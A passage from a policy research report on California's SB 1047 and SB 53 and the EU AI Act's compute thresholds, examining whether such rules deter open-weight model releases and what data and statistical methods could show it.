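These changes dealt with the objection that compliance was impossible, but they did not remove the legal risk of publishing a model that someone else might misuse. A company could therefore still reasonably have decided to keep its largest models closed.

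### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to using cost and compute to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as those the bill covered, and that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should act before a catastrophe occurred.

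Newsom did not mention open-source or open-weight models. The campaign against the bill may have influenced him, but he did not endorse the prediction that the bill would stop open releases in his stated reasons. His main complaint was that the bill covered too few models, whereas many open-source advocates feared it would cover too many.

### What a vetoed bill can show

SB 1047 never took effect, so there is no record of how developers would have complied or how the attorney general would have interpreted reasonable care. It could have affected releases only if developers expected it to become law and delayed or cancelled them between February 2024, when Wiener introduced it, and the veto that September.

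There is no evidence that any developer withheld an open-weight model because of SB 1047. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July, two months after the state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and Llama 3.2 four days before Newsom vetoed it. The licence for Llama 3.2's image models excluded developers in the EU but not those in California. However, both releases were trained with well under 10^26 FLOP, the bill's compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos found that no known model, open or closed, had crossed that threshold by the end of 2024, so no developer was known to have a finished model that the bill would have covered.

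The campaign produced warnings. Lofgren wrote that the "natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models". The passages of Meta's letter quoted in the press contain no threat to withhold a particular model. Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz cited Meta's refusal to release its image-capable Llama models in the EU as a precedent, and Platformer reports that other members of Congress did too. The refusal was a poor precedent because it probably resulted from the dispute about data protection.

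The warnings rested on a forecast that Meta's next generation of models would exceed 10^26 FLOP. Understanding AI thought this easy to imagine, but none of the models Meta released did so. Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, published in April 2025, probably took less than a tenth of that amount. Even Behemoth, a larger model that Meta abandoned, would have needed about 58 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, and it reportedly used more than 30 trillion. Understanding AI had also considered that developers might learn to build better models with less compute and never need to worry about the bill, which has been closer to the truth for open-weight models.

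### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

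Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, with details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or retaliate against employees who report them.

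Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
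| Trigger | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of compute | Over 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No general ban |
| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Modified copies | Reasonable care extends to covered derivatives | No separate duty |
| Security of weights | Protection required before training starts | Large developers publish their practices for unreleased weights |
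| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Financial exposure | 10% of compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

*California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that earlier proposals included a kill switch and third-party audits.

### Why SB 53 asks less of open-weight developers

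SB 53 has no open-source exemption. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting others modify and copy it, so publishing weights counts as deployment. But developers can meet its duties almost as easily with an open model as with a closed one. They can put the required information in the model card and publish it on the same day as the weights.

The security provision covers only unreleased weights, so it stops applying once the developer publishes them. The developer is not responsible for every modified copy. Reporting incidents is harder once people run the model themselves, but the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

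The penalties are also small. Meta took in $1 million in revenue about every three minutes in 2024. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a start-up that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish a report but would not face this fine for failing to do so. SB 53 also does not let the attorney general claim damages for harm that a model causes. Such claims were the main legal risk for open-weight developers under SB 1047.

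The requirement that companies follow their own frameworks could still discourage a release. If a large developer promised not to publish the weights of a model with certain dangerous capabilities, and then published them, the state could fine it for breaking the promise. But the company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A developer worried about this requirement might write a vaguer framework instead of withholding a model.

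### Releases since January 2026

SB 53 has probably not applied directly to any of the prominent open-weight models released since it took effect. Kimi K3, the largest of them by active parameters, would reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold only if Moonshot had used about 160 trillion training tokens, four times as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. Muse Spark Open would need about 400 trillion. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but is unlikely to bring either model to the threshold.

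Meta may still be a frontier developer because of its closed models, whose training compute it does not publish. If so, it is the clearest case of a covered developer releasing open weights under SB 53, with Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and Muse Spark Open in October. It would have had general duties, such as publishing a framework, but would have needed a report for either model only if that model had crossed the threshold.

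Meta nevertheless cleared Muse Spark Open under its own safety framework, so the framework allows open weights if test results are satisfactory. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily.

None of the public explanations this report examines for the releases and closures of 2026 cites SB 53. The American obstacles Zuckerberg listed in August fall outside the law, and the signatories of the July letter on open weights did not name it. Andreessen Horowitz had predicted that developers would leave California to escape SB 1047, but Meta, which is based there, resumed publishing weights eight months after SB 53 took effect.

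This record is weak evidence about what SB 1047 would have done, because the 2024 warnings concerned liability for other people's misuse, which SB 53 does not create. The first open-weight model above 10^26 FLOP will be a better test of SB 53, though the company would mainly have to publish documents.

### New York and Illinois

Other states have followed California. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with New York's RAISE Act, another frontier-model law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is also newer than SB 53. There is no record yet of releases under either newer law to compare with predictions, although developers planning models for 2027 may already be taking these laws into account.

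## Why a release decision is hard to pin on a threshold

Most decisions since 2024 to release or withhold model weights fit more than one explanation. To show that a compute threshold caused one of them, a researcher has to estimate what the developer would have done without the rule, usually by looking at a similar case that the rule did not affect. Economists have standard designs for this, but they are hard to apply to open-weight models because very few models are above 10^25 FLOP and developers disclose little about how much compute they used.

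### Models on either side of the line

The most direct test compares models just above the threshold with models just below it. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP used only about a fifth more compute than one trained with 9 × 10^24, and can do much the same things. If developers published the weights of most models just below the threshold but few just above it, the rule would be the likely reason. The test needs accurate compute figures and a fair number of models close to the threshold.

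Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, only a handful of them open-weight. It lists another 22 that it thinks fall below that level but cannot rule out as exceeding it. Epoch bases some of these estimates on benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute is known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.

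Errors of that size can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. For a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24, it gave 2.0 × 10^25. Both are open-weight models, so a researcher who had only the estimates would wrongly conclude that developers had released open-weight models above the threshold, and would underestimate any deterrent effect.

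Epoch can calculate compute more directly for many open models because their parameter counts are public. Its figures for closed models, the other half of the comparison, are less reliable. Even a direct calculation usually covers only the main training run, not the larger total that counts under the law, which outsiders seldom know.

A researcher could collect more cases by widening the window, say to every model trained with between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But models at the top of that range use ten times as much compute as those at the bottom, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their most expensive models closed. Widening the window therefore makes it harder to tell whether a company kept a model closed because of the law or because of what it cost to train.

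A related method is to look for a cluster of models just under the threshold. Economists use it to detect people who keep their reported income just below the point where a higher tax rate begins. If developers were limiting their training runs in the same way, there would be unusually many models slightly below 10^25 FLOP and a gap slightly above. Measurement error would hide this pattern too. If ten developers each stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, estimates that are typically off by a factor of 2.2 would be scattered between about 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25.

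A cautious developer would also leave a margin, because the Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. To be sure of staying below the threshold, the developer would aim for an estimated total of no more than about 7 × 10^24. Models kept under the threshold might therefore cluster well below it, where several Chinese open models of 2025 already were, probably because their developers lacked chips.

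### Before and after each legal date

A before-and-after comparison could use any of three dates in the Act: its entry into force in August 2024, the start of the model duties a year later, and the start of fines in August 2026. The comparison works if companies did not react before the chosen date and little else changed around it.

Companies could react as soon as EU lawmakers reached their final agreement on the Act, in December 2023. If developers had already cut back on releases in 2024, the "before" period would include part of the effect, and the comparison would understate it. The comparison could also overstate the effect, because the extra two years for older models might have encouraged developers to publish in July 2025 instead of September. Releases would then drop after the deadline even if no developer had cancelled one.

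The repeal of the US compute rule is not a useful test of whether such rules hold back releases, because no known model had crossed its threshold by the end of 2024. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A repeal would otherwise be a cleaner test, since releases should recover once a rule that held them back is gone.

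Small numbers are the most stubborn obstacle. Suppose that without any rule developers would publish four open-weight models above the EU threshold in a typical year, a figure in keeping with the handful known so far. If each release is independent of the others, the number in any one year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events:

P(k releases) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

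where λ is the average number a year. With λ = 4, the chance of two or fewer releases is

e^(−4) × (1 + 4 + 8) ≈ 0.24

Even if the rule had no effect, about one year in four would have half the usual number of releases or fewer. If the rule had halved the average to two, such a year would occur 68% of the time. One such year would therefore be mild evidence of an effect, since it is less than three times as likely with a halving as with no effect.

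Researchers usually call a result surprising if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. By that standard, only a year with no releases would count, and a rule that halved releases would produce such a year just 14% of the time. More years of data help, but slowly:

| Years of data | Releases expected with no chill | Number low enough to be surprising | Chance of seeing it if the rule halved releases |
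|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 14% |
| 2 | 8 | 3 or fewer | 43% |
| 3 | 12 | 6 or fewer | 61% |
| 4 | 16 | 9 or fewer | 72% |
| 5 | 20 | 12 or fewer | 79% |

These odds are optimistic. Developers often publish several related models at once, so real counts vary more than the formula assumes. The table also assumes that the normal rate stays at four a year, but training runs are growing and more companies can reach 10^25 FLOP each year. If the normal rate doubled to eight and the rule halved it, the count would stay at four and the rule would appear to have had no effect.

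The forecast in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is too wide to serve as a baseline for measuring the rule's effect. They counted about 30 public models above the EU threshold and estimated that there would be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If developers would have released 250 models without the rule and released 125 with it, both totals would fall inside that range. Kumar and Manning also warn that the rules could discourage releases, and that their data lag behind and are incomplete.

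Researchers have few cases to study, partly by design. Erben and colleagues recommend setting compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, so a rule that works as they intend will always leave a small sample.

### Europe against other markets

Comparing the EU with the United States and the United Kingdom removes some of these problems, since a chip shortage or a change of corporate strategy should affect all three. The comparison works only if companies make release decisions market by market and the rule does not reach the comparison market.

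Comparing releases across regions works poorly for open-weight models, because a developer uploads a model once and people everywhere can download it. Like GovAI's study, such a comparison would detect only regional delays and withholding, and would miss models that a company cancelled, kept closed or made smaller everywhere.

The United States also lacks equivalents of the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act, so a gap in model releases between Europe and America could come from any of the three. Britain is a closer match to the EU, though not an exact one.

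A researcher could deal with much of this by measuring the gap between the EU and Britain separately for models above and below the threshold, then comparing the two gaps. Stricter privacy regulators or translation costs should delay models of every size, whereas the compute rule should widen the gap only for models above the threshold. But there are again too few cases. The prominent models that Meta and Tencent withheld from the EU alone, or from a few markets including the EU, mostly handled images or video and probably fell below the threshold.

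### Stated reasons, licences and conduct

A researcher can also study a single decision closely, which the statistical designs don't allow. The evidence for a threshold effect would be strong if the company named the rule, its licence restricted the same models and places as the rule, and its conduct changed when the rule did. Meta's licensing did not match the rule, since the company withheld Llama models below the threshold from EU developers but offered them a model far above it.

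One withdrawal was explicitly linked to the AI Act. In a Hugging Face discussion found by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, the owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older open-weight image generators, said it had deprecated them to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act in 2026" and to tidy up its range of models. The Act may well have contributed to this decision, but the 10^25 threshold almost certainly did not, because Epoch AI puts the training compute of the later Stable Diffusion 3 below 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold. The 2026 date fits better with the Act's rules on labelling AI-generated images, which apply at any level of compute and began in August 2026.

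Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also found a developer that claimed its model fell outside the general-purpose rules because it took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. The developer treated that figure as part of the Act, though it appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. This suggests that developers consult compute figures and may rely on them more heavily than the law justifies.

Statements that attribute a release decision to a rule are rare, and the sources can leave out withdrawn models, which matter most here. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues could not retrieve the change history of about 66,000 model repositories because the owners had deleted them, restricted access or made them private during data collection. Repositories deleted earlier do not appear in the data. If a company withdrew a model over the AI Act and removed its page, a search of the platform would not find it.

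Stated reasons can also mislead, because some companies gain by blaming regulation and others by not mentioning it. This problem also weakened GovAI's coding of causes. The method is therefore better at ruling out a threshold as the cause, as with Llama, than at confirming one. If a company withholds the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP everywhere and doesn't explain why, there is no licence clause or statement to check.

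### A chill that researchers could measure

Researchers have had more success with another European law, the GDPR. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied what happened to Google's app store when the law took effect on 25 May 2018. There was no catalogue of all apps, so they built one by repeatedly asking the store for apps similar to those they already knew, until the suggestions contained only new products. They then checked every app each quarter, collecting data on 4.1 million apps between July 2016 and October 2019.

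New apps took time to appear in the data, which could have made the most recent quarters look emptier than they were. The researchers therefore compared groups of apps at the same age, using the model

y(t,v) = age effect + launch-quarter effect + error

where y(t,v) is an outcome, such as the logarithm of the number of apps launched in quarter v and seen by quarter t. The launch-quarter effects show how each generation of apps compares with earlier ones. After the law took effect, the logarithm of new entries was 0.639 lower, which means a fall of 47.2% (e^(−0.639) − 1).

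Existing apps also left the store, 600,000 of them in the quarter when the law took effect, compared with about 100,000 in a normal quarter. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to location or contacts, were about twice as likely to leave within one quarter as those that asked for none (29.7% against 15.6%), as one would expect from a privacy law. The number of new apps that eventually reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so the lost apps included some that people would have used.

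Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app and decided not to launch it. Those unlaunched apps are the equivalent of cancelled AI models, which appear in no public record of releases.

Even this study lacks a proper control group. In the year after the law, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps by developers in each of six distant countries, including Japan and India. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law's effects spread worldwide, but a worldwide cause unrelated to the law would produce the same numbers.

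*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, a reply by other researchers, proposes such a cause. It argues that the study omitted a key variable and probably overstated the exits. It notes that Google began a large purge of outdated apps around the same time, and that the total number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed. Janßen and colleagues had found that the departing apps received fewer updates beforehand, and took this as a sign that developers were avoiding the cost of compliance, but a purge of outdated apps would also remove apps that had received few updates.

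The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google's purge, because the number of new apps in Apple's store also fell by about half. The evidence that the GDPR discouraged new apps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it drove out a third of existing ones.

Janßen and colleagues could also count their products directly, while anyone studying the compute threshold has to estimate which models the rule covers. They had about 200,000 new apps a quarter before the law, while a study of the threshold would have perhaps four relevant open-weight models a year. Researchers still dispute the size of the law's effect despite these advantages.

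### Ways around a threshold

A rule can change how a developer builds a model without changing whether the developer releases it. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. For example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act, which is unsurprising because the law's main duties had not yet begun when they wrote.

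Developers can respond to the training threshold in the same way, because they can reach a given capability by several routes. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much training compute some of these routes save. The last column below applies their figures to a model that would need 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch in the ordinary way.

| Technique | Estimated saving | Training compute in the example (FLOP) |
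|---|---|---|
| Distilling or otherwise reusing an existing model | Up to tenfold | 3 × 10^24 |
| Enlarging a smaller trained model and continuing its training | 20% to 76% | 7.2 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Spending 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer | About a hundredfold | 3 × 10^23 |

These numbers are rough because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes. Their paper also predates the Commission's explanation of how it counts compute. The first technique remains available in Europe, because the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher does not count. Compute used to train the smaller model in the second technique probably counts, so that technique would save less under the EU rules.

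Two companies could also split the work. Suppose one publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other fine-tunes it with 2.5 × 10^24. The finished model took 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so under the Commission's indicator it would not become a provider. Apparently neither company would face the presumption of systemic risk.

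Extra compute at the answering stage suits open-weight models particularly well because the user runs the model and pays for the computation, so the developer can make a model more capable without spending more on training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the EU's threshold and the revoked American one both ignore this compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that companies were already turning to reasoning at the answering stage because larger training runs were bringing disappointing returns, which would make training thresholds a worse guide to capability. Developers have since trained open models on more than twice the 15 trillion tokens he took as typical, so the main training run has kept growing, but his point about the rules does not depend on that growth having stopped.

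A model built in any of these ways would still come out on time with open weights, in Europe as well as elsewhere. A researcher counting releases would therefore find no chilling effect, even if the developer had chosen the design to avoid the systemic-risk duties. Reasoning models also make training compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate it for these models, because the extra computation they use when answering may change the relationship between scores and training compute.

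To tell whether a developer chose a model's design because of the law or to save money, a researcher would need to see internal plans or a design change that followed a change in the threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and open-weight developers soon began training models with 3 × 10^25, this would suggest that the old threshold had been holding them back.

### The data that would settle the question

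It would be easier to tell whether a threshold affected a release if developers disclosed their training compute. Erben and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with company employees in 2025, when DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had published detailed information about its training methods or compute use. The Commission should now receive figures for models above the threshold. Researchers could compare models on either side of it without exact figures if developers of smaller models also said whether they had used less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP, between that and 10^25, or more.

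Someone would have to check the compute figures that developers report. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a calculation based on the hardware with one based on the model's parameters, since a false report would have to fit both. To detect undeclared training runs, they discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

Notifications to the Commission could reveal decisions that no other source records. A company may notify the Commission before the main training run, and the notice stays on file if the company later drops the model or keeps its weights closed. The Commission could publish yearly totals of models notified, released with open weights, released with closed weights and abandoned, without naming any of them.

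Such totals would need careful interpretation because some abandoned models will have performed badly, as Llama 4 Behemoth reportedly did. There are also no notifications from before August 2025 to compare with, and developers that ignore the law or stay below the compute threshold don't send any. Researchers could fill some of these gaps with a confidential survey, like the one of German app developers, asking companies about models they decided not to publish or deliberately trained smaller.

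The third requirement is release records from after August 2026, because only they can show how companies behave when fines are possible. A useful record would give each model's release date in the EU, Britain and the United States, its licence, any excluded regions and whether the developer published the weights. Existing lists are incomplete. Epoch AI covers publicly announced notable models whose compute it can estimate, and says the true number of models far below the frontier, around 10^23 FLOP, could easily be four times its projections. Training-data summaries can fill some gaps, because they give a rough idea of how many tokens a developer used, but AIAL found them very hard to locate. OpenAI, for example, had put its summary on a general help page about the Act.

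The next test comes on 2 August 2027, when models that were on the EU market before August 2025 must comply. Janßen and colleagues argue that a costly law discourages new products as soon as developers see it coming, but drives out existing products only when it takes effect, because their owners already know how much those products earn. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 are open-weight models above the threshold that bring their developers little direct income. If Meta and Mistral document and assess these models, or leave them online without doing so, the duties will have proved bearable or easy to ignore. If the companies take down their official copies that summer but keep smaller models of the same age online, the threshold would be the most likely explanation.
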